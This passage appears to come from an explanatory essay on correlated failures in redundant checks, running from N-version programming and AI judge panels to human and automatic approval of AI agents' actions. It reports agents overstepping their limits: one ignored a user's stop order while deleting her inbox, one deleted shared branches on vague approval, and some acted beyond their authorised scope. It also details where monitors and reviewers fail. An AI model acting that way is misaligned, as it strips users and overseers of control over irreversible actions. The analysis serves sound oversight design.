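Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that they had good reason to think correct. Each version produced 241 results per input, mostly intermediate steps, and any wrong result counted as a failure. The experiment therefore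 measured errors of any kind, not how often a version would wrongly unlock the button.

Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the versions failed independently, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that two or more fail on one input is:

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

If the versions failed independently, their observed failure rates would predict about 126 inputs in a million on which more than one version failed. There were 1,255, including two on which eight versions failed. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, whereas 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

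Bad habits learned at the same university do not fully explain the shared failures, because programs from different universities also failed together. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. In one case, the program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

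Voting still helped, and Knight and Leveson later reported that the average failure rate was 0.07% for single versions and 0.004% for groups of three that voted. That is nearly a twentyfold improvement, but it would have been more than 600-fold if the versions had failed independently. Results also varied widely around the average, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

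### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students argued that the experiment had not tested the method properly. They objected that students had written small programs alone, as coursework, with too little testing. In UCLA's own experiment, six teams used six programming languages, and the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted included only one identical pair.

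Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no test of independence in the UCLA group's papers. They also argued that UCLA's 64-page specification dictated so much of the design that the six programs were nearly the same, which left little diversity to test.

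Their best evidence was a NASA experiment with 20 programs, which used a development method close to UCLA's and also found that the programs did not fail independently. One of the critics, John Kelly, had worked on it. Voting among three versions reduced the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%, which was again a useful reduction but smaller than it would have been if the versions had failed independently.

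The replication is evidence against the claim that careless methods produced the result. It does not show how strongly errors would coincide in a larger program written by professional engineers. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied.

### Why separate work produces shared failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programs can fail together even if their authors have no contact at all. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of all possible programmers whose version would fail on it. This measures how hard the input is. If two programmers are picked at random, then, averaged over all inputs:

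P(one given version fails) = average of θ

P(both versions fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Unless every input is equally hard, the variance is positive, so the chance that both versions fail is greater than the product of their average failure rates.

Suppose several checkers decide whether sensor reports show an earthquake. For 98% of reports the answer is obvious and every checker gets it right. The other 2% are hard, perhaps because a quarry blast resembles an earthquake, and each checker gets half of them wrong, so each is wrong on 1% of all reports. Two checkers are both wrong on 2% × ½ × ½, or 0.5%, of reports, which is 50 times the 0.01% expected if their errors were independent. Three are all wrong on 0.25% of reports, 2,500 times the expected rate.

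The checkers in this example never influence each other. But if one is wrong, the report must be hard, so the chance that the next checker is also wrong rises from 1% to 50%. In the beta-factor model, such errors would be attributed to a shared cause. Here that cause is the difficulty of the report, which would remain even if the checkers were in separate buildings.

Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many programs a majority vote would need to keep its failure rate below one in a billion. They assumed that the programs had an average failure rate of 0.02% and that no input would make more than 10% of programs fail. Under these assumptions, the vote would need 17 programs, while five would be enough if the programs failed independently. They chose the assumed figures for illustration because they had no data on how difficulty varies between inputs.

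A majority vote can even be wrong more often than a single program. If an input leads 60% of programmers to make an error, a two-of-three vote gets it wrong 65% of the time, and votes among more programs are wrong even more often. Opening the gate only when all three programs agree would reduce false activations on that input to 22%. An AND rule never increases false activations, but each added check is another way to miss a real event.

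Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extends the same reasoning to redundant hardware whose chance of failure depends on its operating conditions. For example, three ground-motion sensors from different factories may still all perform badly in the same storm.

### Choosing methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every programmer is drawn from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, consider what happens if a project makes its teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method, A and B, then has its own measure of difficulty:

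P(both versions fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, and the two programs then fail together less often than independent ones would.

In the example above, suppose a second kind of checker also finds 2% of reports hard and gets half of those wrong. If the two kinds find entirely different reports hard, they are never both wrong. If half of their hard reports are the same, they are both wrong on 0.25% of all reports, which is still half the rate for two checkers of the same kind. For them to both be wrong less often than checkers with independent errors, fewer than one in 50 of their hard reports must be the same.

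That condition is hard to meet. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the data from the 1986 experiment and a negative one in data from another experiment. Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case "rather a contrived one". It shows that negative correlation can occur, but it gives a designer no reason to expect it.

Using different methods is still worthwhile if they are equally reliable, because they usually share fewer weaknesses than two uses of one method. But adopting a worse method for the sake of variety may reduce reliability overall. Keeping teams apart can also make mistakes in the requirements harder to catch. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because it would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps them find such mistakes.

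Like the one-in-a-million limit for nuclear weapons, very low rates of joint failure are hard to confirm by testing. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 uses and their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in 100 million uses. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where failures must be this rare.

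### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Language models have made it much cheaper to produce many versions of a program, and *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with this. Developers can also use several models as checkers. In either case, the benefit depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared many models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

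| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

They also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, and compared the ratings for 450 of the combinations with human ratings. The models' differences from the human ratings were again strongly correlated, although these differences aren't necessarily errors, because people can reasonably disagree about who suits a job.

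Choosing models from different developers only partly reduced shared errors. On HuggingFace, two models of average accuracy with different developers and different base architectures gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time, about three times as often as chance would predict. Sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture added about 8.

More accurate models also made more similar errors. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 points more often, while sharing a developer added 2 points. One explanation is that better models fail only on hard questions, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory would suggest. Another is that some of the "errors" are mistakes in the answer key, which good models would all contradict in the same way. All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so if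 the pattern has continued, the more accurate models now in use may make even more similar errors.

Models from different companies can also make the same errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A designer who picked these two for variety would have had almost no protection when both were wrong, because their answers would nearly always have matched.

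These percentages do not directly give the risk for a gate. On a question with ten options, two models can be wrong in different ways, and their disagreement serves as a warning, but on a yes-or-no question two wrong answers always match. The designer of a yes-or-no gate therefore needs to know how often both models are wrong at once, which also depends on each model's error rate.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These figures probably overstate how much the models share mistakes. The study measures error as the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so two forecasters who sensibly gave a fair coin a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data.

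### Panels of AI judges

Developers often use language models to judge other models' output. Kim and colleagues tested this practice by using one model's answers as the answer key for the rest. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was sometimes especially large for models from the judge's own developer. In a gate where one model checks another's proposed action, the reviewer could likewise approve a mistake that it would have made itself.

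Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. If k judges have an average correlation ρ (rho) between their errors, their votes are worth about this many independent ones:

effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten open-weight models on choosing the better of two responses. They were equivalent to 3.5, 3.4 and 2.9 independent judges on three datasets. On one of these datasets, judges from the same model family made noticeably more similar errors.

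The formula also implies that judges with an average correlation of ρ can't be worth more than 1/ρ independent judges, however many are added. Ten judges worth 3.5 independent ones have an average correlation of about 0.2, so even 100 judges like them would be worth fewer than five. Adding a less correlated judge could raise this limit.

The effective number measures how much an average of the votes can be trusted, not how often every judge is wrong at once, which is what matters for a conjunctive gate. In the nine-judge study, all nine were right on 290 of about 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been expected to be wrong on fewer than one item. They were all wrong on 15% of the items where they were either all right or all wrong.

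About half of the errors on those 51 items came from judges wrongly labelling something a contradiction. If all of a gate's reviewers share a bias like this towards seeing problems, the gate will fail to act, whereas a shared bias towards approval causes false activations.

### Changing the evidence

Another remedy is to vary what the checkers see. Paul Ammann and John Knight took programs from the 1986 experiment and, when one failed, ran it again on a slightly altered input. Littlewood and colleagues report that the chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. A small change to the input can avoid a narrow error, such as a mishandled borderline case, but not a broad one.

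Running two copies of the same software slightly out of step can have a similar effect. In one set of records from Tandem computers, which ran this way, the second copy kept working through 82% of software failures. Many of those failures required a particular combination of conditions inside the machine, which seldom arose in both copies at once. But an AI reviewer that misunderstands what a tremor looks like would probably repeat its mistake on a reworded report.

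A separate measurement adds information about the ground, which rewording a report does not, and it can expose errors in the sensor as well as in the reviewer.

### Several reviewers reading one sensor report

Suppose the earthquake gate sends each sensor report to several AI reviewers, and all of them must agree that it shows an earthquake. In 30% of false alarms, a sensor fault produces a report identical to one from a real earthquake, so any reviewer that would approve the real report also approves the false one. In the other 70%, the report contains signs of the fault, but each reviewer misses them 10% of the time.

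| Checks that must all approve | False alarms that pass |
|---|---|
| One AI reviewer | 37% |
| Three AI reviewers with independent errors | 30% |
| Three AI reviewers who find the same reports hard | 32% |
| One AI reviewer and a separate gas-pressure sensor | 4% |

The third row assumes that a fifth of the reports with visible signs of a fault are hard and that each reviewer gets half of those wrong. The last row assumes that the pressure sensor wrongly indicates broken pipes in 10% of false alarms, whatever the report contains. If one surge could disturb both sensors, the figure would be higher.

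The two extra reviewers cut false alarms by 5 to 7 percentage points, but no number of further reviewers could bring the total below 30%. Even a far more capable model could not find a fault that left no trace in the report. The pressure sensor does much better because it measures something else, so it can also stop false alarms caused by such faults. It would miss an earthquake that broke no gas pipes, but cutting the power would prevent fewer fires in that case.

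Extra reviewers also make the gate miss more real earthquakes, as extra sensors do under an AND rule. The reviewers add fewer misses when their errors are correlated, because they then tend to reject the same true reports.

A designer who still wants several reviewers should test them together and count how often they all approve a false report, instead of multiplying their separate error rates. The choice of test reports matters as much as their number. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together, perhaps because test writers overlook the same cases as programmers. Reports from real false alarms, such as quarry blasts and power surges, would therefore make better tests than invented ones. They would be just as useful for testing human reviewers, who also cannot find a fault that left no trace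 in the report.

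## Human approval of AI agents' actions

Many gates on AI agents depend on a person who reads each proposed action and approves or rejects it. This positive-contact condition is useful only if the person approves right actions more often than wrong ones. The weight of an approval as evidence can be calculated in the same way as the weight of silence in the earthquake gate:

P(approval, given a right action) ÷ P(approval, given a wrong action)

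The weight of a person's approval as evidence is the rate at which they approve right actions divided by the rate at which they approve wrong ones. If they approve 95% of right actions and 5% of wrong ones, the weight is 19. If they approve everything, the weight is 1, and their approval is no evidence that an action is right. In recent experiments with AI agents, the weight was between about 1 and 4.

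### Older experiments on advice and alarms

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or its lack of an alert, instead of checking for themselves. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students watch instruments in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it.

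People also answer alarms less often when the alarms are usually false. James Bliss and colleagues reported in 1995 that most students answered alarms about as often as they expected them to be true. A student who answers a quarter of alarms, and can't tell true alarms from false ones, ignores about three-quarters of the true ones.

Rare dangers are also harder to notice. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images for hidden objects, much as airport staff search X-rays of bags. They missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Approval requests from AI agents are more like the second case, because nearly all of them are harmless.

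### Approving what an agent proposes

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject 12 requests each from a simulated agent. Half the requests broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only the totals from a set of invoices, but the agent asks to send a file with the full invoices. The file name and the recipient both look fine, so a reviewer who sees nothing else has no reason to object.

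Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Wrong requests approved | Right requests approved | Weight of approval | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 1.7 | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 2.1 | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 2.7 | 39 seconds |
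| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24% | 86% | 3.6 | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information, and the benefit of arranging it better is less certain. Only 20 people used each display. After adjustment, the last display reduced wrong approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

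*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget or permanently deleting an old timesheet. The 34 people who had to approve every action allowed 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the other seven, which gives a weight (the ratio of the two rates) of 2.3.

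Some of these extra actions were fairly harmless. Thirty of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would probably welcome. Excluding that action, the share of extra actions they approved falls to 32%.

Another 35 people first set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the extra actions that the agent asked about. The share of extra actions that this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that decided on every action case by case. Yan recruited some of this group later and did not assign them randomly, but the result was similar to what one would expect from a weak enabling order, since choosing "ask" leaves the decision to the later approval.

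The largest experiment, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), had the worst result. In it, 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent in a test environment. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which the software would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

Ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests. If the testers approved harmless commands at about the same rate, their approval had a weight of only 1.1. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic ran the study on its own product and used it to justify changing the product, so an independent replication would be valuable.

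Suppose that 1% of requests are wrong. With reviewers like Anthropic's testers, 0.9% of approved actions would still be wrong. That share would fall to 0.6% with reviewers who saw Hossain and colleagues' short description, and to 0.3% with those who saw the best display. The last two estimates may be optimistic, because half of the requests in that experiment were wrong, and people notice problems less often when they are rare.

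*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks. Real reviewers may know their own files well enough to spot a mistake that a volunteer would miss, but they also have other work to finish.

### Repetition, confidence and explanations

Repeated requests seem to tire reviewers. In Anthropic's experiment, testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

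Reviewers often don't notice that they have checked too little. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent wrote code with a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. Asking reviewers how sure they are would therefore have caught few of these mistakes.

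Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Careful checking probably explains part of this difference, but repairing the code also takes time. Skill seemed to matter too, since the seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, but these groups are small.

A visible failure may briefly make people more careful. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. Over the whole experiment, participants did no better after seeing a failure than before.

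Explanations can increase confidence without improving decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. A new display showed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error.

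People who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process. One participant believed an entry in the agent's log that three items had gone into a shopping basket, although the basket on the screen held two. The agent had written the log itself, so the log contained the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues designed their display to avoid this problem by taking its facts from a separate recorder of the agent's actions.

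### What approval rates can show

Anthropic has published two approval rates for Claude Code, 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% in a later article. Neither rate shows whether the approvals were right, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely, which is plausible, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with, such as which feature to build first. The planted commands are much better evidence of careless approval because the researchers knew the right answer.

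Approval rates can still reveal changes in behaviour. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analyses 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code changes written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Over the same period, approval rates for code written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. They may have become careless about agents' code or learned which changes they could safely trust. Counting the defects they let through would help distinguish these explanations.

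*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how people who work in software make permission decisions, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A product that treats every approval as a sign of trust could therefore start asking less often because its users are tired.

Many users stop reviewing individual actions. The news site The Decoder reports that, in an Anthropic study, new users of Claude Code automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, and that this share grew with experience. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let certain commands run without a permission request. Nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

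### Replacing the reviewer with an automatic check

Anthropic responded by moving most of these decisions from people to software. In its "auto mode", an AI model reviews actions, allows those it judges safe and blocks those it judges dangerous. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the mode as a preview in March 2026, and Anthropic made it the default on its individual and team plans in August. If the model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

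The automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89%. People caught only six of the 116 it missed. A gate that required approval from both would therefore have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the automatic check alone.

If the testers and the automatic check had erred independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116 commands instead of six. The commands the software missed were apparently also harder for people to recognise, like the difficult inputs in the experiments with separately written programs.

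In an earlier test, the automatic check allowed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had actually gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. The check also runs on one of Anthropic's models, so it may share some of the agent's errors, as other AI reviewers do.

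In the same test, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, so it rarely interrupts ordinary work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is sensible if the reviewer has time and good information, but someone who has already clicked through 50 requests that day would be little use as a reviewer.

Operators can measure how well their reviewers catch wrong requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a request, and occasionally showing them a wrong request that the system will block whatever they decide. These planted requests serve as a proof test of the reviewer. A reviewer who catches 30 out of 30 probably misses fewer than 10% of wrong requests of that kind. Planted requests also make wrong requests less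 rare, which may help reviewers stay alert.

### Deciding which actions need approval

Asking less often leaves reviewers with more attention for the requests that matter. The scientific computing platform PegasusAI Studio does this by treating actions differently depending on where they take effect. Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026), in *Pegasus AI Studio*, describe its default policy:

| Action by the agent | Does the user have to approve it? |
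|---|---|
| Reading logs, documentation or the state of a job | No |
| Editing files in the user's workflow and data folders | No |
| Writing anywhere else in the user's home directory | Yes |
| Submitting a workflow to the shared computers | Yes, even if the user has turned off approval for routine commands |

Files outside the project folders need approval partly because some of them contain the agent's own permission settings. Submitting a workflow needs approval because it starts work under the user's name on computers that other scientists share. Claude Code makes a similar distinction and lets its agent edit files in the project folder without approval, on the grounds that programmers keep earlier versions and can review the changes.

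This policy is better than asking about everything, but it can make the remaining approvals harder. An agent may edit a dozen files without asking and then request permission to run the workflow. A user who approves that request in effect approves all the edits too, possibly without having read them. The request would be more useful if it listed what had changed since the last run.

A file's location is only a rough guide to how much damage an edit could do. Deleting the only copy of a dataset inside a project folder may be worse than changing a minor setting outside it. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests should show whether the user could undo the action, which would let people focus on actions they could not undo.

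In one case study, two attempts to reconstruct images of a black hole failed because some software packages were missing. The agent found the cause, the user approved its repairs, and the third attempt completed all 55 jobs. This shows that an approval policy need not prevent useful work, but not that users would reject a bad repair. So far, the platform's users have mainly been its developers and their collaborators.

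Thareja and colleagues have not yet let any of the approval-gated actions run unattended. They first want evidence that an agent can perform an action reliably without correction, and they have built the software to record what happens after failures. They had no user feedback to report when they wrote the paper. Waiting for this evidence is sensible, because a high approval rate alone would be a poor reason to remove the approval requirement.

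### Accidents with missing or misread approval

In one accident, a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her real inbox. Yan recounts that it did not stop when she told it to. The approval condition existed only in the agent's instructions, so nothing outside the agent blocked deletions she had not approved. Her order to stop also relied on the agent to obey it. A gate between the agent and the mailbox could have enforced both the approval condition and the order to stop.

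The other case comes from Anthropic's internal log of accidents. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a software project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and deleted those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. In this case a person had given an instruction, but the agent took vague approval of a goal as specific approval of an irreversible action. Showing the user the list and asking for approval to delete those branches would probably have prevented the mistake.

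Larger collections of reports suggest that missing approvals are common in such accidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request lacked information the user needed to make a decision, and some reports had both problems. For instance, a request to run a program called "setup" does not show which files the program will change.

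These reports can't show how often agents cause damage, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong. In the reported cases, human approval failed either because the requests were uninformative or because the user had switched them off. Better wording would help only with uninformative requests. When the user has switched requests off, some other condition has to stop the action, such as a rule that no agent may permanently delete files without a backup.

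Some AI agents in 2026 also acted outside the scope that their operators had authorised.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while the agents are working, because reviewing the output afterwards misses some errors and cannot reverse every action. The inbox accident supports this point about timing. But the experiments suggest that people are also bad at watching an agent all day, so the argument is strongest for requiring approval at a few well-chosen moments.

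### The European rule that two people must confirm

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act will require at least two people to approve a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as software that compares faces on a street camera with a database, before an organisation may act on it. Each person must verify and confirm the match separately, and must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

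The two-person requirement doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner. It also doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception could be large, because police and border agencies are among the main users of remote identification.

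The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027, along with the other duties for high-risk systems of this type.

Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stay aware of automation bias. It does not require the two people who make the separate checks to use different evidence, so both may compare the same two photographs. According to the Act's introductory text, one of them may be the person operating the system, and an automatic record of their checks could be enough.

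Face recognition makes the task difficult for both people in the same way. The software searches a large database for the most similar face, so when it is wrong, it tends to pick someone who closely resembles the person in the picture. In a 2015 experiment by David White and colleagues, people who searched for an adult's face in lists chosen by such software were wrong more than half the time. Trained passport officers did no better than students, but specialist facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate, which suggests that the Act's requirement of competence may matter as much as the number of people.

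### When a second approver adds evidence

Early research on automation bias gives reason to doubt that a second person helps much. In 2000, Skitka and colleagues compared individuals with two-person crews who monitored the same kind of automated system. The crews were as likely as individuals to miss events the system had not flagged and to follow its wrong advice.

A rough calculation from the recent experiments suggests that it is better to have one reviewer with the relevant facts check an AI agent's requests than two reviewers who lack them. If two reviewers see the short description used by Hossain and colleagues, both must approve, and their errors are independent, they would let through 30% of the wrong requests and 84% of the right ones. One reviewer with the best display let through 24% of the wrong requests and 86% of the right ones. The total time is about the same, with two reviews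 of 16 seconds each compared with one of 33 seconds.

It is optimistic to assume that two approvers' decisions are independent. In Yan's experiment, approvers differed little in how they treated most of the extra actions, but nearly all of them allowed the call to the airport. If two of them had decided separately on every extra action, both would have approved about 20%, compared with 16% if all the actions had been equally likely to be approved. This small difference excludes any effect of two colleagues discussing a request, or of one relying on the other to read it.

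Human approval adds more when the approver obtains evidence independently. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of people who made charts with AI, recommends showing a second view of the data, but only if the software calculates it separately from the first. Designers can't expect users to make such checks unprompted, since people in the study tried to verify the data only three times in 60 sessions.

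The order of the checks matters too. *ReproBridge* (2026), a system for testing whether others can reproduce the results of machine-learning research, has two human reviewers each trace a reported result back to the original commands and raw outputs. Each records a judgement and the evidence for it before they compare notes, so neither can copy the other's conclusion. An error in the original records could still mislead both reviewers.

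In the earthquake gate, the operators' screen might show only the sensor reports that the gate has already used. Suppose an operator would approve a power cut in 95% of real earthquakes and 80% of false alarms, because the screen looks nearly the same in both. The approval would then have a weight of about 1.2 (95% divided by 80%) and would raise the chance that an alarm is real from 0.05% to 0.06%. A second operator at the same screen would add even less if both tended to accept the same false alarms.

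An engineer in the district with the old gas pipes could look outside to check for an earthquake. If the engineer confirmed 80% of real earthquakes and 1% of false alarms, a confirmation would have a weight of 80 and raise the chance of a real earthquake to about 4%. But the gate would fail to act in a fifth of real earthquakes, and it might fail in others because nobody could reach the engineer. A designer could accept those failures for a power cut that the operators can still order themselves.
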